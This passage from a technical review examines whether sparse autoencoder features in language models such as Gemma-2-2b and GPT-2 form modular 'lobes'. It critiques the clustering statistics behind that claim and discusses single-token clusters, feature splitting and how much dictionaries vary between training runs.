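The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each coordinate of the decoder direction a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability for each lobe. Li and colleagues trained it on 80 per cent of the features and tested it on the other 20 per cent, about 3,300 features. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions within each lobe, averaged over the lobes. With k lobes, a classifier that always guesses the biggest one scores 1/k, however big that lobe is.

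The accuracy scale on the significance plot runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Chance is 0.5 for two lobes and 0.33 for three, so this range suggests that the test used two lobes and that the real directions gave an accuracy somewhere near 0.8.

That is much better than the 64 per cent match between the clusterings. The gap makes sense because the classifier is trained on the lobe labels, so it can find the dividing line that best fits them. Clustering by direction doesn't use the labels and divides the features wherever the geometry is most uneven. The directions therefore contain quite a lot of information about a feature's lobe, but the boundary between lobes is not the most prominent division in the geometry.

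A classifier's high accuracy in predicting lobes from directions also doesn't mean that the features of a lobe are close together. Gemma-2-2b's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction in that many dimensions has coordinates of about 1/48 in size. Suppose the directions are random except for a small shift along a single axis, +0.0175 for one lobe and −0.0175 for the other. A classifier using that axis would be right 80 per cent of the time, yet two features in the same lobe would have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.0003, which is zero for most purposes. This example is constructed, and the clustering test is evidence that the real directions are less extreme. But the word "lobe" suggests that features are near one another, which is a stronger property than being predictable from direction.

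### What 954 standard deviations means

Li and colleagues compared both results with what chance would produce. For the clustering test, they repeatedly shuffled the direction-cluster labels among the features and recomputed the AMI. For the classifier test, they replaced every decoder direction with a random unit vector and retrained the classifier. The real AMI was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled values, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions. They conclude that the lobes are real and "not a statistical fluke".

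The paper is right that the result isn't a fluke. Choosing phi because it gave the best match of five affinities would inflate the figures slightly, but not nearly enough to explain them. However, the 954 mostly reflects how many features there are, so it is a poor measure of how strong the relation is.

For two clusterings into equal halves, the calculation is short. If the labels of N features are unrelated, 2N times the mutual information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing by 2N, and then by ln 2 (the entropy of an even split), gives the standard deviation of the AMI under shuffling:

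$$\text{SD} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,N \ln 2} \approx \frac{1.02}{N}$$

The dictionary has 16,384 features, so one standard deviation is about 0.00006, and 954 standard deviations equal an AMI of 0.059. This fits the scale of the plot and corresponds to the same 64 per cent match, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

With the same 64 per cent match, a dictionary of 1,000 features would have given a result about 58 standard deviations above chance, and the million-feature dictionary that Gemma Scope provides for the same layer would have given about 61,000. The number also depends on the score used. If you count the share of features with matching labels instead of computing the AMI, the same result is about 37 standard deviations above chance, because AMI grows roughly with the square of the match's excess over 50 per cent.

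The same applies to the classifier's result of 74 standard deviations above chance. If chance accuracy was 50 per cent and the classifier reached about 80 per cent, each standard deviation was about 0.4 percentage points. A nearly useless classifier that was right 52 per cent of the time would then have been five standard deviations above chance.

Both baselines are also easy to beat because they remove every relation between firing and direction, so any link between the two, whatever its cause, will produce a huge number.

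### Close neighbours

Perhaps the most direct evidence that firing and direction are related is an analysis in the appendix of Li and colleagues that doesn't use clusters. They ranked each feature's neighbours by the similarity of their decoder directions to its own, then computed the phi coefficient between the feature and each neighbour. For comparison, they also computed phi between the feature and one drawn at random. Pairs of features with more similar directions had higher phi.

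This analysis does not require choosing a number of lobes, and unlike the classifier, it measures closeness directly. But it concerns pairs of near neighbours, so thousands of small, tight clusters of features would produce the same result without any large lobes.

The pattern was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0, where the model has only looked up its tokens' embeddings. Li and colleagues note that many features in the first two layers correspond to single words. At layer 0, a word's direction can't yet depend on the text around it, which may be why it is a weaker predictor of which other features will fire in the same block.

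### Separate groups or slices of a continuum

Both tests can reject the null hypothesis even when the features don't form separate groups. For example, features could lie along a smooth range from pure prose to pure code, with both their firing and their directions changing gradually along it. Cutting this range in half by co-occurrence and again by direction would split it in roughly the same place. The AMI would then be above zero, and a classifier would do well, especially on features far from the cut. A map of the features would also have two colours, even though the range has no gap.

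The t-SNE maps can't answer this question, even though they appear to. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that any map with well-separated clusters can come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This is possible because t-SNE gives the same result if you add a constant to all the squared distances between points. A large constant makes the distances nearly equal in relative terms, so the clusters almost vanish from the data while the map stays the same. When they did this to measurements of 2,638 cells, the clusters in the data became far weaker, but the map was practically indistinguishable from the original.

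A t-SNE map of decoder directions may be unreliable. The squared distance between two directions of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so if most pairs are close to perpendicular, most squared distances are close to 2. Bergam and colleagues show that when all distances are nearly equal, tiny changes to the data can lead t-SNE to produce any map it is able to produce.

The large patches of one colour on the lobe maps are still evidence that neighbours tend to share a lobe, because Bergam and colleagues' altered data kept the same order of distances, so each point had the same nearest neighbours. The empty space between patches is not reliable evidence of anything.

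Density clustering is a more direct way to look for gaps. The HDBSCAN algorithm groups points that are packed more densely than their surroundings and labels the rest as noise. In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder Matrix*, Team Steer ran it on decoder directions, and it labelled more than 90 per cent of them as noise at every layer of Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller language model, the best layer had about 35 per cent of its features in clusters. The clusters were small and often easy to interpret. One had 17 features for compass directions, and another had seven for the days of the week and one for "yesterday".

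This looks more like a diffuse cloud with some tight clumps than two or three separate groups. It's weak evidence against large lobes because Team Steer allowed clusters of as few as three features. That setting suits finding small clumps, and a big, loose lobe could easily be classed as noise. Their post is also informal and describes work in progress.

The number of lobes is also unsettled. Both tests work for any number of clusters, so scoring above chance with two doesn't show that two is the right number. The modularity score Q could have helped, but Li and colleagues don't report it for their co-occurrence graph. They also didn't run their tests on neurons from the same model, so we don't know how much more modular Gemma looks when you measure features instead. That comparison matters if the reason for using features is that polysemantic neurons hide clusters.

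### Firing frequency

A duller explanation for the match is that both clusterings partly sort features by how often they fire.

Because phi links common features only weakly to rare ones, clustering by phi could put common features in one lobe and rare ones in another. A feature's direction is also related to its frequency. In another appendix, Li and colleagues took a different layer-12 dictionary of the same width, with 176 active features per token, and ranked its features from common to rare. The directions of the rarest third aligned more with the leading principal components, the axes along which the model's activations vary most.

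If frequency affects both the lobe and the direction, the two will match even if the subject of the text has nothing to do with it. Neither shuffling the labels across all features nor using random directions rules this out or shows how much of the agreement is due to frequency. A better baseline would shuffle labels only among features that fire about equally often, to show how much of the 64 per cent frequency doesn't explain. Frequency could account for a fair part of the agreement, but probably not all of it, since one lobe was most active on code and mathematics, which a division by frequency alone would not obviously produce.

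### Other models and other texts

All the measurements of the match's size and significance come from one dictionary at one layer of one model, with text from one collection. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of either test on another model, layer or corpus, although Li and colleagues have released their code. In a summary of their work, their institute, IAIFI, lists as an open question whether the structure holds across model families and scales.

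Changing the corpus could matter a lot, because it changes the lobes but not the decoder directions. In a corpus with no code, features for code would hardly ever fire, so there could be no code lobe for the directions to match. Suvorikova and colleagues measured the effect of a milder change. They trained five SAEs on a tiny model of children's stories, with different random starting points, and scored how differently the SAEs' features fired. By this score, the same SAEs differed 2.6 per cent more on stories about family than on stories about animals. In three larger models, they found no clear difference between topics. Those texts were all fairly similar, however, so the result is weak evidence about a corpus very different from the Pile.

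The closest thing to a test on another model showed almost no match between when features fire and which direction they point in. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, studied 2,048 of the 24,576 features of an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. They drew a graph for each feature. Its nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and an edge joins two tokens that appear together there at least three times.

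They compared the graphs using an adapted Weisfeiler–Lehman procedure, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours. Each token starts with a label based on how often it appears with the others. In each of three rounds, every label is replaced by a weighted average of its neighbours' labels. Two features count as similar if their graphs end up with similar tallies of labels. The comparison ignores which tokens are involved, so a feature for Spanish and a feature for German could look alike if their tokens are connected in a similar pattern.

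Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues divided the features into ten clusters by this measure, and separately into ten clusters by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. As a third method, they clustered features by simple counts of their top tokens. They compared clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of features are grouped together in both clusterings or separated in both. Like AMI, it is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. They also labelled each feature by whether its top tokens were mostly letters or mostly punctuation and other symbols, and computed purity, the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster. Alphabetic purity is the same share, computed only over clusters in which letters are the most common label.

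| Clusters based on | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity | Match with the graph clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 | – |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 | 0.208 |

A match of 0.002 is what you would expect from unrelated clusterings. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasise the alphabetic column, where the token graphs produced one mainly alphabetic cluster and the decoder directions produced none. But the overall purity of 0.754 is apparently just the share of features that are symbolic, and putting every feature in a single cluster would give the same score. The graph method improves on that by 0.006, and simple token counts do much better than either.

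This is compatible with the lobe result, because the two studies measure different things. Li and colleagues asked whether features fire in the same blocks. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues asked whether the tokens around one feature are connected in a similar pattern to the tokens around another. Two features can have similar patterns without ever firing in the same document. A link between direction and one measure of firing therefore may not hold for other measures.

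Their corpus was also much smaller, at 78,749 tokens, compared with up to 51 million in the lobe study. A program generated it from templates in 13 styles, including Python, web addresses, emails and short passages of Japanese. They report a check on a separate corpus of generated Python code, where the clusters matched the original ones with an index of 0.944. But they used the Python code only to select active features, which left 2,030 of the 2,048, and then clustered those again using the similarities from the first corpus, so a close match was almost guaranteed.

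## Smaller groups and shorter stretches of text

Researchers who measure whether two features fire together must decide how far apart the features can fire and still count. Li and colleagues counted two features as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Others have counted only features that fire within 16 tokens of each other, or on the same token, and found groups of a few features instead of lobes of several thousand.

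### What a long block does to the counts

In the dictionary behind the lobes, an average token has 41 active features out of 16,384, so an average feature is active on 0.25 per cent of tokens. If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, and each firing is independent of the others, the chance that it fires at least once in n tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Within 16 tokens | Within 256 tokens |
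|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.25% | 4% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |

If every feature fired at the average rate, a single token would have 41 active features, which make 820 pairs. A block would have about 7,760 active features, which make 30 million pairs, more than a fifth of all the pairs in the dictionary.

The phi coefficient subtracts the overlap expected by chance, so these accidental pairs don't create lobes by themselves. But common features become hard to assign to a lobe. Suppose one feature fires in 47 per cent of blocks, and a second feature, which fires in 92 per cent, fires in all of those too. Their phi is still only 0.27, because the second feature fires in nearly every block anyway. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a substantial fraction of SAE features are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Such a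 feature would fire in almost every block, so its phi with any other feature would depend on the few blocks where it didn't fire, and its lobe assignment would mean very little.

Features fire in burstier patterns than the formula assumes. A feature for chess openings might fire dozens of times in an article about chess and never in the next thousand documents. A feature active on 0.25 per cent of tokens fires 0.64 times per block on average. If it fires ten times in every block where it appears, it appears in only 6.4 per cent of blocks, rather than the 47 per cent given by the formula. Bursts also make block counts informative, because two features whose bursts fall in the same documents will share far more blocks than expected by chance.

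There is some indirect evidence of bursts in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where the lobes were found. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own SAEs on that layer and ran documents from the Pile through the model. After a feature fired, they measured how strongly later activations still pointed along its decoder direction. This signal faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so some of it depends on the document staying on one subject. How long it lasted varied a lot between features. A lingering signal makes the feature more likely to fire again, but it isn't the same as repeated firing.

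The rule that a feature counts only if its strength is above 1 also matters more in a long block, because the feature has 256 chances to pass and needs only one. The average of 41 includes every strength above zero. If half of an average feature's firings were too weak to pass, independent firing would put it in 27 per cent of blocks instead of 47. The rule also affects features unequally, because each feature in this dictionary has its own learned threshold. A cut-off of 1 changes nothing for a feature whose threshold is higher, but could remove most firings of one that is usually weak. Li and colleagues report lobes for only one cut-off.

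Counts over long blocks therefore mostly reflect subject matter. On a single token, two features can fire together only if both respond to that token in its context, so single-token counts reflect how features combine to describe one small piece of text.

### Groups on a single token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, counted features that fired on the same token. They used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. One was a Gemma Scope dictionary with the same layer and width as the one used to find the lobes, but with about 80 active features per token.

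They extracted the clusters in four steps:

1. Record which features fire on each token. For GPT-2 they generally ignored strengths of 1.5 or less, to reduce noise.
2. Score each pair by Jaccard similarity, counting tokens instead of blocks.
3. Remove the weakest edges, raising the cut-off until the largest connected group has at most 200 features.
4. Treat each group that is still connected as a cluster, and each feature with no edges left as isolated.

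In Gemma, many features fired together on the token that marks the start of a text. This pushed the cut-off very high, so special tokens like this one were excluded.

Unlike the spectral clustering used for lobes, this procedure doesn't force every feature into a group. But the limit of 200 excludes anything as large as a lobe, so the absence of lobes from these results is not evidence against them.

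One cluster, at layer 0 of GPT-2, has eight features for the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day. The eighth, the hub, is linked to the others and looks like a second Tuesday feature when studied alone. GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, and the hub fires alongside a day's own feature when the space is missing. You would miss this role if you looked only at the hub's strongest activations. Two features in a cluster need not fire together. The Monday and Tuesday features respond to different tokens but share a cluster because both are linked to the hub.

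At layer 12 of Gemma, a cluster fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. Its hub is active in all of these phrases, while other features respond to particular ones, such as "some of" and "all of". The dictionary represents quantities in between by mixing two features. In "many of", the "some" and "all" features are both active, but the "some" feature is stronger. In "almost all of", the "all" feature is stronger.

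A third cluster, at layer 8 of GPT-2, has five features that fire in the strings of letters and digits at the end of social-media links. Different features are active at different distances from the start of the string, so together they may encode position within a span of roughly ten characters. Clarke and colleagues had not yet tested how accurately the position can be recovered.

Other clusters seem to reflect ambiguity. One in GPT-2 separates uses of the word "how", such as asking a question or expressing degree ("how difficult this is"). When the use is unclear, activation splits between several features.

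These examples come from a search by eye for clusters that made sense, so we can't use them to estimate how common such clusters are. The clusters in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2. Both models also had clusters with puzzling gaps. Gemma's cluster for number words has "two" to "ten" but not "one", and GPT-2's cluster for months lacks May, even though the dictionary has a feature for it.

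Clarke and colleagues also compared SAEs of seven widths at layer 8 of GPT-2, from 768 features to 49,152. In wider dictionaries, clusters were smaller and a smaller share of features belonged to a cluster, though this share eventually levelled off. The researchers suggest that a small dictionary represents a red circle with one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a large one has room for a single "red circle" feature. If so, some of these clusters result from the dictionary's small size, and the model itself may not combine anything.

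Co-occurrence fell partly because the number of active features per token levelled off at around 30 as the dictionaries grew. At that point, doubling the width cuts the average pair's rate of firing together to about a quarter, whatever the features mean. Pairs that fire together more often than chance predicts also became less common, which is better evidence of a real change. Cluster sizes are harder to compare, because the search for a cut-off can produce a different one for each dictionary.

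The trend can't hold for every group, either. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* reports that the smallest SAE tested had a single feature for all weekdays, while the largest had one for each day. The dictionary must be wide enough to have separate day features before they can form a group.

### Circles of days, months and years

Clustering SAE features by the similarity of their decoder directions, without counting firings, also groups the days of the week together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* to look for underlying features that need more than one dimension and can't be split either into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

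The reason for clustering directions is that an SAE should represent a circle with many features. Two features are enough to reach every point in a plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on the circle, and SAE training penalises that. With more features, the SAE can spread them around the circle and use only a few at a time. Neighbouring features then have similar directions, so clustering can find them. Features did spread out in this way in small SAEs trained on artificial circles.

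They divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations using only that cluster's features, then plotted the result along its main axes of variation. They inspected about 500 clusters and found three clear circles: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. On a combined score for how hard each cluster was to split, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000.

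In a larger model, Mistral 7B, a simpler method produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 features. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of these clusters and again found circles for days and months, but no other obvious cases. Circles may be rare, or they may be the easiest shapes for a person to recognise.

There is evidence that the model uses these groups, which is not the case for the lobes. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved the activation for the day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the plane they had found by clustering SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly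 to the prompts.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, about the number expected from guessing. Finding a tidy group of features therefore does not show that a model can do the task the group seems suited to.

### Groups that follow the subject

Luo and colleagues built a kind of SAE that sits between single tokens and long blocks. An ordinary SAE processes each token separately. A Persistent SAE gives feature j a running state h, which combines its previous state with its activation a on the current token:

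$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The SAE learns a separate λ for each feature. If λ is near zero, the feature's state follows the current token, and if λ is near one, the state changes slowly over many tokens. For most features, the state changed quickly.

One of their tests is relevant to the length of the window. They joined four sentences, on biology, physics, business ethics and politics, and compared the tokens using the slowest 1 per cent of features. With only the activations on each token, the average similarity was 0.17 between tokens from the same sentence and 0.14 between tokens from different sentences. With the running states, the gap between the two averages was 0.57. This is a single short example, but both comparisons use the same features, so the larger gap comes from accumulating activity over several tokens.

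To find groups, they counted how often each pair of features fired within 16 tokens of each other and divided this count by the number expected by chance. They then grouped each feature with its eight highest-scoring partners. As illustrations, they chose three groups from the small model Pythia-160M, which concern sport, clinical studies and family.

One experiment tested whether such groups follow the subject by joining 256-token segments of exam questions. Each segment was followed once by a new document on the same subject and once by a document on a different subject. In Gemma-2-2b, the partners of a feature that had fired in the first segment were more active when the subject stayed the same, and this difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The difference was smaller for the feature itself and absent for random features matched on frequency and λ.

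Luo and colleagues chose the partners using separate documents, so the result is not an artifact of the selection. But they ran this test only on the Persistent SAE, whose training rewards features that remain useful over many tokens. Groups of features in an ordinary SAE may follow the text's subject less closely.

They also trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject from the states of Gemma's features. It scored 0.80 with only the slowest 1 per cent of features and 0.83 with all 16,384, where guessing scores 0.5. If ordinary dictionaries are similar, a minority of a lobe's features could account for much of its connection with a subject.

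### Do the small groups fit inside the lobes?

The groups differ in more than size:

| Groups | What links two features | Size | Where a feature can belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobes, Li and colleagues | Firing in the same 256-token block | Thousands | Exactly one lobe |
| Clusters, Clarke and colleagues | Firing on the same token | 2 to 200 | One cluster or none |
| GPT-2 clusters, Engels and colleagues | Similar decoder directions | About 25 on average | Exactly one cluster |
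| Topic groups, Luo and colleagues | Firing within 16 tokens | 9 | Its own group and possibly others |

Lobes, single-token clusters and circles group features by different relationships, so they shouldn't be treated as the same structure at different scales. Features in the same lobe tend to fire in roughly the same kind of document. Each feature in a single-token cluster helps to describe the same sort of token as some other member. Features in a circle point in similar directions and may be alternatives that seldom fire at once.

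As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether the small groups nest inside lobes. In the change from two lobes to three, the code and mathematics lobe stayed mostly intact while the English one split. This hints at nesting, but only among large lobes.

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) came closest to a test at several scales in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which studied a biology textbook. They took a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 and kept only features specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for contrast. They then counted how often features occurred together in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter and chapter. On a map based on the sentence counts, activity from each chapter was concentrated in one region, with subchapters occupying smaller areas within it.

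Nesting would produce this pattern, but all of it lies within one subject, so it can't show whether the regions fit inside a lobe. Some of the pattern is also unsurprising, because the selection of features favoured those concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters.

Other researchers have looked for trees of general and specific features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes "feature families", in which specific features fire with a general parent but rarely with one another. The parent resembles the hub in the days-of-the-week cluster. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested SAEs trained on visual data and found that good hierarchies are hard to obtain. One reason is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a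 specific feature fires instead. This would break the links between a parent and its family even if the concepts themselves were nested.

This could be tested directly and fairly easily by computing single-token clusters and lobes on the same dictionary, then counting how many clusters lie entirely within one lobe. With two lobes of equal size, a cluster of five unrelated features would fall within one lobe by chance one time in 16. The comparison would need to control for firing frequency, because Jaccard similarity is high only between features that fire about equally often, and the lobes may also differ in how often their features fire.

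Topic groups would probably pass more often than single-token clusters. A group for clinical studies fits with scientific papers, but phrases such as "some of" and "all of" occur in almost any kind of English text, so their features have no obvious lobe to share.

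## Would another dictionary give the same clusters?

The case for looking for modules among SAE features depends on the assumptions that these features don't mix unrelated things and that the model uses them as units. If either assumption is false, some of the clusters could come from the dictionary rather than the model. The following hypothetical example shows how.

### How a dictionary can create clusters

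In a toy example, a model processes equal numbers of mathematics texts and prose texts, and it has three underlying features. Feature a is active on every token of mathematics, and b on every token of prose. Feature s is active only on the word "therefore", which appears in half of the texts of each kind. Two features are linked if they fire in the same text. The graph is a chain, a–s–b, because a and b never fire in the same text. No split of this graph has a modularity score Q above 0. Grouping s with a, for example, puts half of the edge weight inside a cluster, but the share expected by chance is five eighths, so Q = −1/8.

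Now suppose an SAE has room for four features. If its dictionary contains a, b and s, it needs both s and either a or b to represent the word "therefore". It can use fewer active features by replacing s with two features, one for "therefore" in mathematics, with direction a + s, and one for "therefore" in prose, with direction b + s. Every token then needs only one active feature, and the reconstruction is just as exact. The graph splits into two separate pairs, and Q rises to 1/2.

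The model still uses s for both kinds of text, so the clean separation exists only in the dictionary. The phi coefficient, which Li and colleagues used for their labelled lobes, gives the same result. It is 0 between a and s, and 0.58 between a and the mathematics version of "therefore".

The split also makes features that fire together point in similar directions, although the underlying features do not. If a, b and s are at right angles and equally strong, the mathematics version of "therefore" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a, but only 0.5 with the prose version of the same word.

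A dictionary can also make separate clusters look connected. If the model had two unrelated features for "therefore", a narrow SAE might represent both with one entry, linking the clusters they belong to.

### Different starting points

Training an SAE starts from random weights. If the model's activations fully determined the features, two SAEs that differed only in their starting weights would learn the same dictionary. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this by training two SAEs of 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. The researchers paired the features one to one across the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and decoder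 direction both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partner's.

The two SAEs shared only about 53 per cent of their features. In a follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the figure was 42 per cent for a pair of the same size, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

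Many of the features found by only one SAE were interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses features that another would find, and the features listed in a lobe depend partly on the training run.

The amount of variation depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2 and made smaller comparisons elsewhere. They called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs had a feature with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. This is how three types compared at a width of 16,384 and similar sparsity:

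| SAE type | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The steadiest type gave the worst reconstruction. The lobe dictionary is a JumpReLU SAE, which falls in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the same width and layer as in the lobe study. In these SAEs, 56.3 per cent of features were stable, only 1.3 per cent were unstable, and the remaining 42 per cent reappeared in some runs but not in nearly all of them. This is much more reassuring than the Pythia result, although the comparison used only decoder directions.

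In GPT-2, the unstable features also mattered less. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and many responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for the difference in frequency.

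### Wider dictionaries

An SAE's width also changes which features appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching, and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

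Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction when added, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had 657 such features relative to the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Features with a close match tended to make the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, so Leask and colleagues had to remove the smaller SAE's version first.

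Sometimes a broad feature in a small SAE became several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which is called feature splitting. Some features in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of those features, like Clarke and colleagues' "red circle" feature. A combination uses one active feature instead of two, so a penalty on active features favours combinations if the dictionary has room for them. This is also why the constructed SAE had two versions of "therefore".

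A second SAE, called a meta-SAE, was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE to see whether real features break down into parts. It had only 2,304 features and used about four for each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts leave out a lot, since the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions.

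A combined feature fires only where all its parts are present, so it usually appears in fewer kinds of document than each part does. A wide dictionary could therefore look more cleanly divided than a narrow one trained on the same model. The number of features in a subject's lobe also depends partly on the chosen width. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier finding that small SAEs have features for mathematical text in general, while larger ones have features for particular kinds of mathematics.

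Dictionary width also affects how reliably features fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how often features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fire on texts similar to those that normally activate them. The average rate fell as the dictionary grew from 65,000 to a million features. Each missed firing can remove a co-occurrence from the count. Clarke and colleagues had already found smaller clusters in wider dictionaries.

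Dictionaries of different widths also appear to share many features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text differed more, but those from each pair of collections still shared between 26 and 59 per cent of features.

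Their theory is that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under this and some further assumptions, wider SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. General features lost to splitting should also return once the dictionary is wide enough, and they found cases where this happened. If the same is true of Gemma, a still wider dictionary would replace the two versions of "therefore" with s itself. Layer 12 of a language model may behave differently from a text embedding, though. The guarantee also doesn't cover atoms that always occur together in the training data, because no SAE can separate them.

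### Features that occur together are hard to separate

The lobes are built from co-occurrence, which also makes it difficult for an SAE to find the right features. This is clearest when a specific feature, such as "lion", never occurs without a general one, such as "animal". A dictionary that matches these two features needs both to be active for every lion. A sparser dictionary has one feature for lions, whose direction includes the animal part, and another for animals other than lions. It reconstructs lions just as well with only one active feature, which is why training can lead to feature absorption.

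Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption with features for the first letter of a word. They counted a case as full absorption if none of a letter's main features fired strongly enough and another feature supplied a substantial part of the information. Full absorption occurred in 21.4 per cent of cases for the best of the three ordinary types of SAE they trained on GPT-2, and in 17 per cent for an SAE on Mistral 7B.

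Absorption probably distorts clusters based on single tokens more than it distorts lobes. A block of 256 tokens contains many other words on which the "animal" feature can fire, so it can stay linked to the "lion" feature even if it doesn't fire on the word "lion".

Theory does not fully predict what a trained SAE will do with such features. Alexis D. (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on artificial data in which some features occurred only alongside others. The best solution to the underlying mathematical problem is known to merge a nested pair, but in 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the true features or merged them as predicted. The SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but they used about ten times too many active features, and the median similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.5 to 0.7.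 In another experiment with artificial features, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found clear recovery only when co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

These results come from toy settings, and real SAEs may do better or worse. But they suggest that an SAE is least reliable for features that often fire together, which are the features that make up a lobe.

### One feature in many pieces

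A cluster can also consist of fragments of a single underlying feature. The circle of months found by Engels and colleagues lies in a plane, and one decoder direction covers only a line. Dalili and Mahdavi prove how many directions an SAE needs if the underlying feature fills part of a d-dimensional space and only k of the directions may be active at once, with k smaller than d. To reconstruct every point of length t with an error of at most ε, the number N must satisfy

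$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where C is a constant that depends on d, k and how much of the space the feature fills. For a plane with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles this minimum. For a four-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies it by eight. The directions crowd together as their number grows, so neighbours become nearly parallel. If k is at least d, the problem disappears, because d perpendicular directions can reconstruct everything exactly.

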